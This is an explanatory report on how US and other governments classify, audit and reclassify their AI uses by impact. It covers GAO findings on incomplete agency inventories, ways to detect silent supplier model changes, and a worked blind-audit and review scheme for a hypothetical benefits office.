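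When it is unclear what counts as a single AI use, agencies make errors even if they aren't trying to avoid requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units then began using it to choose taxpayers for audits based on their risk of noncompliance, but the IRS kept all three uses in one entry. GAO wanted separate entries, partly so that the IRS could judge whether each use was high-impact. The IRS disagreed because the three uses had a similar goal.

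GAO has the better argument here, because choosing a taxpayer to audit for research and choosing one who looks suspicious are different decisions about different people. GAO also wanted to split an entry that combined a tool for translating computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. That split matters less for classification, because both parts would probably be routine.

Some uses have no classification because agencies did not list them. The IRS left out identity checks by a contractor, ID.me. The responsible officials said they had not known that ID.me used AI. The IRS also left out tools that help its criminal investigators gather information online. At DHS, the inspector general found 66 uses that the department had listed internally but excluded from public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS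 AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

These problems are harder to catch when agencies lack staff. The IRS introduced quality reviews of its entries in 2024 but suspended them in early 2025 after losing staff. Its AI governance team then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, which is too little for a reviewer to judge a use's impact. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries of an inventory with 126 active uses, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

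The Small Business Administration (SBA) had even less in place. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, according to Bracken. The SBA identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, which is unsurprising given that it had no process for finding them. A narrow reading of "high-impact" may also have contributed, since managers considered the unlisted fraud pilot not high-impact. Officials could not tell GAO (2026) why the SBA had published no inventory before March 2026, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. The agency has agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

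Staffing was already a problem in late 2022, when Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for the inventories of 220 federal agencies and sub-agencies for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). Months after the deadline, they found none for 168 (76%). Many of the 168 may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also looked at 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or trying AI. Of those, 23 (47%) had no inventory. The researchers blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, along with instructions that did not make clear which agencies had to report or what counted as AI.

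A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Two of those 20 inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. Inventories have since become more complete. GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information. Agencies across the government also leave far fewer answers blank, though they can still misclassify a tool in a complete inventory.

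Some agencies haven't finished the assessment. Of the 1,045 linked uses that agencies had rated as neither rights- nor safety-impacting in 2024, 86 had no class in 2025. The Department of Commerce left the category out of its inventory. DHS wrote that it would identify the potential impacts of a résumé-screening tool during the impact assessment, although the tool was already in use.

The same thing happens outside the United States. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024 and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register, so outsiders could not have assessed most of them either.

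### Were most of the exits correct?

Agencies could defend the 44 exits as corrections, arguing that these tools never needed the extra safeguards. In 2024 agencies were applying the labels for the first time, and some probably chose the higher one to be safe. The Office of Personnel Management has since said that agencies were too cautious about AI in hiring. The new list of presumptions is also somewhat shorter.

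This must be true of some exits, and a few agencies gave reasons that support it. DHS wrote that its Consular Consolidated Database works as an advanced search function for visa data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That reason is specific enough to dispute, for example by pointing out that officers use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud.

But if agencies had mainly been correcting mistakes, similar tools should have ended up in the same class, and in the cases of PATTERN and the VA scanners they did not. More uses should also have moved up. Agencies moved 44 linked uses out of the top class and only 13 into it from below, although an agency correcting overcautious 2024 classifications would produce the same imbalance. Most importantly, at least 18 of the 44 exits (41%) have no stated reason. The rules allowed this, so those exits aren't necessarily wrong, but there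 is no evidence that they corrected mistakes, and they are the cases where it is most needed.

Some exits from the top class were right and a few look wrong, but nobody outside the agencies can tell whether most were right or wrong. Even if all 44 were mistakes, agencies would still have kept five in six of the serious uses in the top class.

The larger problem may be uses that agencies never classified as high-impact. Agencies rated 902 linked uses as low-impact in both years. If 5% of those ratings were wrong, that would be 45 uses, as many as left the high-impact category. Das and colleagues could not measure this error rate because they closely read only the uses for which agencies had to give the fullest accounts. They acknowledge that lower-impact entries may describe oversight differently. They did find that agencies gave a high-impact rating to fewer than half of the tools that sort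 or prioritise cases, although these tools influence which cases get close scrutiny.

### What public records can't show

Agencies' descriptions of their AI in public inventories may differ from how their staff use it. Das and colleagues did not observe any agency at work or interview its officials. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the descriptions because they are typically a single sentence and lack the context needed to understand how an agency uses the tool.

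The information DHS publishes is not always enough for an outsider to judge its claims about its tools. ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. DHS classifies the app as high-impact and says sufficient monitoring is in place, but it publishes no monitoring results or error rate, according to EconoTimes. ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. DHS exempted another tool, ELITE, which extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants, on the grounds that officers review and validate the leads. An outsider would need to know how often officers reject an address to judge that reasoning, and the inventory does not include that figure.

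Changes in wording are just as hard to interpret. ICE began using its Hurricane Score in 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. The tool rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. In its 2024 entry, ICE named bias and false positives as risks and reported that people could contest the result. In its 2025 entry, it mentioned only false positives, described the score as "one of many factors", and said the law precluded an appeal. Officers may have started relying less on the score between the two entries, or someone may have rewritten the description. Case files and system logs could show which happened, but neither is public.

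Other public documents can sometimes fill a gap. The SBA's unlisted pilot, for example, appears to be the subject of a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir, listed in federal contracting records as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". However, IRS procurement officials told GAO that contract documents may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI.

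## Reviewing and changing a classification

An entry that is accurate when staff write it can be wrong a year later. An entry at the Internal Revenue Service became outdated when two more units adopted the agency's tool for selecting research audits. The heating office therefore needs a list of events that trigger a review of an entry, and a way to find mistakes that those events would not reveal.

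### What should reopen an entry

| What changed | Example from the heating office | Where the office would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its data | The tool starts reading bank statements | Supplier notices and repeated tests |
| The population | The allowance opens to people who live on boats | The scheme's rules |
| The law | Claimants now have two weeks to appeal instead of a month, so a late letter does more harm | The lawyer's check of each legal code |
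| Volume | Holds double in a cold winter, and clerks can't clear them in five days | System logs |
| Autonomy | The tool sends letters that it used to draft | Permissions on the tool's account |
| The human step | Clerks stop opening the evidence before they confirm a hold | System logs |
| Appeals | Tribunals overturn twice the usual share of refusals | Appeal records |

The office has to check whether clerks still open the evidence, because nobody will report it when they stop. It also needs to set a number of successful appeals that triggers a review. If 50 claimants appeal each quarter and one in ten normally wins, ten or more wins in a quarter would happen by chance only about once in ten years, so ten is a reasonable trigger. A quarter with few successful appeals is much weaker evidence that clerks are still reading the files, because people whom the office wrongly refuses may not appeal.

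A trigger should start a short check, perhaps twenty minutes, of whether any answer behind the class has changed. Most checks will end there.

### Two definitions of a significant change

OMB's definition of a significant modification covers updates to the AI itself and changes to the conditions or context of its use that make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Canada instead gives two open-ended lists of examples. These lists formally determine when a system from before April 2020 comes under the directive, but the Government of Canada says a department that significantly modifies a newer system must also update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

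| Change | OMB's definition | Canada's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Better analytical capabilities | Counts if earlier evaluations would now mislead | New assessment |
| A different group of clients | Probably counts, as a change of context or scope | New assessment |
| Use for another service, or by another department | Counts if the purpose or context changes significantly | New assessment |
| Retraining | Depends on the effect | None, unless it significantly affects the system's capabilities or functioning |
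| Maintenance, security patches, or an unchanged move to another host | Would rarely count | None |
| Officials stop checking the output | Probably counts, as a change in the conditions of use | On neither list |

Retraining is difficult to classify. Suppose the heating tool wrongly holds 1,000 of 20,000 claims both before and after its supplier retrains it, but wrong holds among the 2,000 claimants who heat with oil rise from 100 to 400. This retraining would probably meet OMB's definition, because an earlier evaluation that found a 5% error rate would now mislead anyone who relied on it for oil users. A manager could still treat the retraining as a minor change, since the overall error rate remains 5%. Someone has to measure the effect before applying the definition, and busy staff may skip that step because they assume there is no effect.

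Canada's lists are more useful for deciding when to review a classification, while OMB's definition is more useful for deciding what to redo. OMB also requires the impact assessment for a high-impact use to state what reassessment will follow a significant modification. Routine tools have no such assessment, so the office needs its own triggers to notice when people start using one for more serious work.

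### When the supplier changes the model

An office that rents a model may not know when the system changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines silent updates as changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. It scores nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model currently offered is the one the company evaluated. The product name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A supplier can also change the instructions or safety filters around a model without changing the model itself. The study covers only public documents and ordinary access, so an agency may be able to get more information or access by contract.

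American cloud rules now give agencies less warning of changes to the services they use. According to *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services, providers no longer need the government's permission to improve their own services. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) allows a provider that adds a model to an approved AI service to tell customers up to 10 business days after finishing, provided that federal data doesn't reach new services. Routine updates need no notice. Only larger changes, such as a new AI capability that uses federal data differently, require 30 business days' warning. If a service immediately sent the heating office's claims to a new model, the office could process about 770 claims before it was told of the change.

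These categories mainly reflect security risk, and a model can start refusing more claims without becoming less secure. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* leaves accounting for the risk of such changes to the agency officials who authorise a service.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires contract terms that let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, and says the supplier should not have access to the data used in independent tests. The right to test matters because six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that restrict, or arguably restrict, benchmarking. The 2024 memorandum that this one replaced went further, telling agencies to make contractors notify them and get their acceptance before adding new features, according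 to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. An office can still ask for those terms.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, contractors would make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version of a model, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old version. They would also have seven days to report any change they identify that materially weakens the safeguards. GSA published a revised clause in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*), so an office should check the latest text before copying these terms.

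The office can also test for changes itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and some services return the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" every hour, record the probabilities for the start of its reply, and test whether their averages have shifted by more than the usual fluctuation. This costs about $0.14 a year for one service, against $146 and $332 for two older methods. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. None of the suppliers they had asked about earlier findings confirmed a change. The test can't show what changed or whether it matters, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace return the probabilities. Any such monitor has to balance false alarms,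 missed changes and cost (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

A test on real work is more useful to the heating office. The office can keep 300 old claims with known answers and run them through the system every week. It first runs them several times on the same version to learn how many answers normally vary. If three usually vary and one week 20 do, something has probably changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced it.

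Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the change, and the office could adapt their scheme. Staff would note a new filter or instruction in the entry. If the answers to the stored claims shifted, staff would do the short check. If errors passed a limit set in advance, officials would take over the decision until the office had re-evaluated the tool. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so the office would have to set its limits from its own results.

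### Who classifies, who checks and who may overrule

Both governments start with the staff who run a tool, since they know it best. Under the directive published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme normally completes the assessment. OMB wants trained officials to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the results.

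The people who classify a tool usually want to use it. Suppose the head of claims has promised to clear a backlog by March. Classifying holds on claims as high-impact would add an impact assessment and a series of approvals. Staff could get a lower classification without lying, by describing a hold as a short delay and not mentioning that it falls in winter.

The office can divide the work like this:

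| Task | Who does it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the facts and propose a class | The team that uses the tool | It can't approve its own proposal. |
| Check the class | Someone from outside the team, such as an appeals or privacy officer | The checker looks at logs and real cases as well as the entry. |
| Raise a class | The checker or the chief AI officer | The change takes effect at once. |
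| Lower a class | The chief AI officer, if the checker agrees | The old class stays in force until both have signed. |
| Settle a dispute | A board with legal, privacy and civil rights members | The team that uses the tool has no vote. |

Similarly, M-25-21 describes the chief AI officer's power to revisit determinations only as a way to move a use into the high-impact category. But exempting a use that is presumed high-impact doesn't need the officer's approval, and if nobody notices that a use fits the list of presumptions, the officer may never hear about it. The officer also has to promote AI within the agency, which makes it awkward to slow down a popular tool. Large agencies must have an AI governance board, chaired at deputy secretary level, which could settle disputes, although the chief AI officer is its vice-chair.

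OMB requires an independent reviewer to share any comments with the official who accepts the risk. To count as independent, the reviewer only needs to have had no part in developing the tool. A use that is classified too low never reaches this reviewer, so the check in the table has to come earlier and cover every class.

Canada's test of independence is stricter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expects peer reviewers to disclose past involvement, professional or personal ties, and payment, and recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department. It also warns that two departments reviewing each other's work may appear biased. Three small offices could avoid this by having the first review the second, the second review the third, and the third review the first.

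### A blind audit of the routine entries

Routine entries get the fewest other checks, so a wrong one can last for years. Suppose a department has 800 entries, of which 600 are routine, 150 significant and 50 high-impact. It can audit the routine ones in five steps:

1. It draws 59 routine entries at random.
2. It mixes in 20 entries from the higher classes, so that the second team can't assume every entry is routine.
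3. It removes the class, and the reasons for it, from all 79.
4. A second team classifies them, after looking at the logs and a few real cases for each.
5. Someone from neither team settles every disagreement.

If 5% of the routine entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct entries in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the audit finds no error, the department can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

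The calculation assumes a large inventory. For 200 routine entries, a sample of 51 would be enough, and an office with only 30 should check them all. Even if the sample contains no errors, almost 30 of the 600 entries could still be wrong. Lowering the limit on the error rate to 1% would require a sample of 299 with no errors. The audit also cannot detect a mistake that both teams make, such as reading "principal basis" too narrowly.

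Suppose the second team finds one error. A mail-sorting tool also deletes duplicates, and it has deleted some new wage slips by mistake. The department reclassifies that entry at once and looks for the same cause elsewhere, starting with every tool that can delete a document. A sample of 59 would contain at least one error about 45% of the time even if only 1% of entries were wrong, so one error doesn't mean the inventory is bad. But the department can no longer claim an error rate below 5%, because the upper limit is now about 7.8%, or 46 entries.

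If the department draws another 34 entries after finding one error, and passes the inventory if they are clean, the confidence falls to about 92.5% because the inventory has had a second chance to pass. A department that can accept one error should decide so beforehand and draw 93 entries from the start, since one error in a planned sample of that size also supports a limit of 5%. If the department finds several errors, it should go through all 600 entries.

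Reviewers should check every downgrade, not just a sample. Suppose the department lowered 12 entries to routine last year, and four of those changes were wrong. A random sample of 59 of the 600 entries would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four. Checking all 12 takes about three days. A downgrade also removes safeguards, often to the benefit of the team that proposed it. Agencies gave no reason for at least 18 of the 44 uses they moved out of the top federal class. A mistaken upgrade mostly wastes staff time, and the affected team will soon complain.

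### Recording a change

A record should let a stranger work out why the class changed. Das and colleagues recommend stating the old and new categories, the responsible office and the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. This is how the heating office might record a downgrade:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which claim a clerk opens next |
| Old class | Significant, 2 March to 31 August 2026 |
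| New class | Routine, from 1 September 2026 |
| What changed | The office hired two clerks in May. The tool, the law and the criteria are the same. |
| Reason | Clerks now open every claim by the next working day, so the order no longer affects when anyone is paid. |
| Evidence | Logs for June to August: 2,940 of 3,000 claims opened on the day they arrived, and 60 on the next working day |
| Names | The head of claims (proposed), an appeals officer (checked) and the chief AI officer (approved), each by name |
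| Next review | The class returns to significant on 1 November unless the October logs show the same speed. |

A reason is too general if it still makes sense with another tool's name in front of it. An example is "The output is not a principal basis for a decision," which would fit almost any tool. The reason above fits only this queue, and anyone with the logs can check it.

The office keeps the old entry, with the dates when it applied, and links it to the new one. A claimant who appeals in October about a delay in July can then find out which safeguards were in force. The office should also store its own copy of any supplier notice that led to a change, since FedRAMP requires providers to keep these notices for only 12 months.

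### How often to review

OMB asks for periodic updates to impact assessments without fixing an interval. An agency could set one by estimating the harm that could build up between reviews. Suppose a change doubles the heating office's wrong refusals from 95 to 190 a year, starting the day after a review, and nothing else reveals it. Another 95 households would lose money they are owed before the next review if reviews were yearly, and about 48 if they were every six months.

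For the department with 800 entries, a year's work might be:

| Work | Number | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact entries, every six months | 100 reviews of 50 entries | 6 | 600 |
| Significant entries, every year | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Blind audit of routine entries | 79 | 1 | 79 |
| All downgrades to routine | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Short checks after a trigger | 300 | ⅓ | 100 |
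| **Total** | | | **1,103** |

That is about three-quarters of one post. Reviewing all 800 entries as thoroughly and as often as the high-impact ones would take 9,600 hours, or more than six posts, and reviewers would spend most of that time on lower-impact tools, such as those that sort mail.

A new tool needs its first review sooner. OMB tells agencies to make an initial high-impact determination while they are still deciding what to buy, before anyone has used the tool on a real case. Three months after launch, reviewers can see from the logs what staff do with its output.
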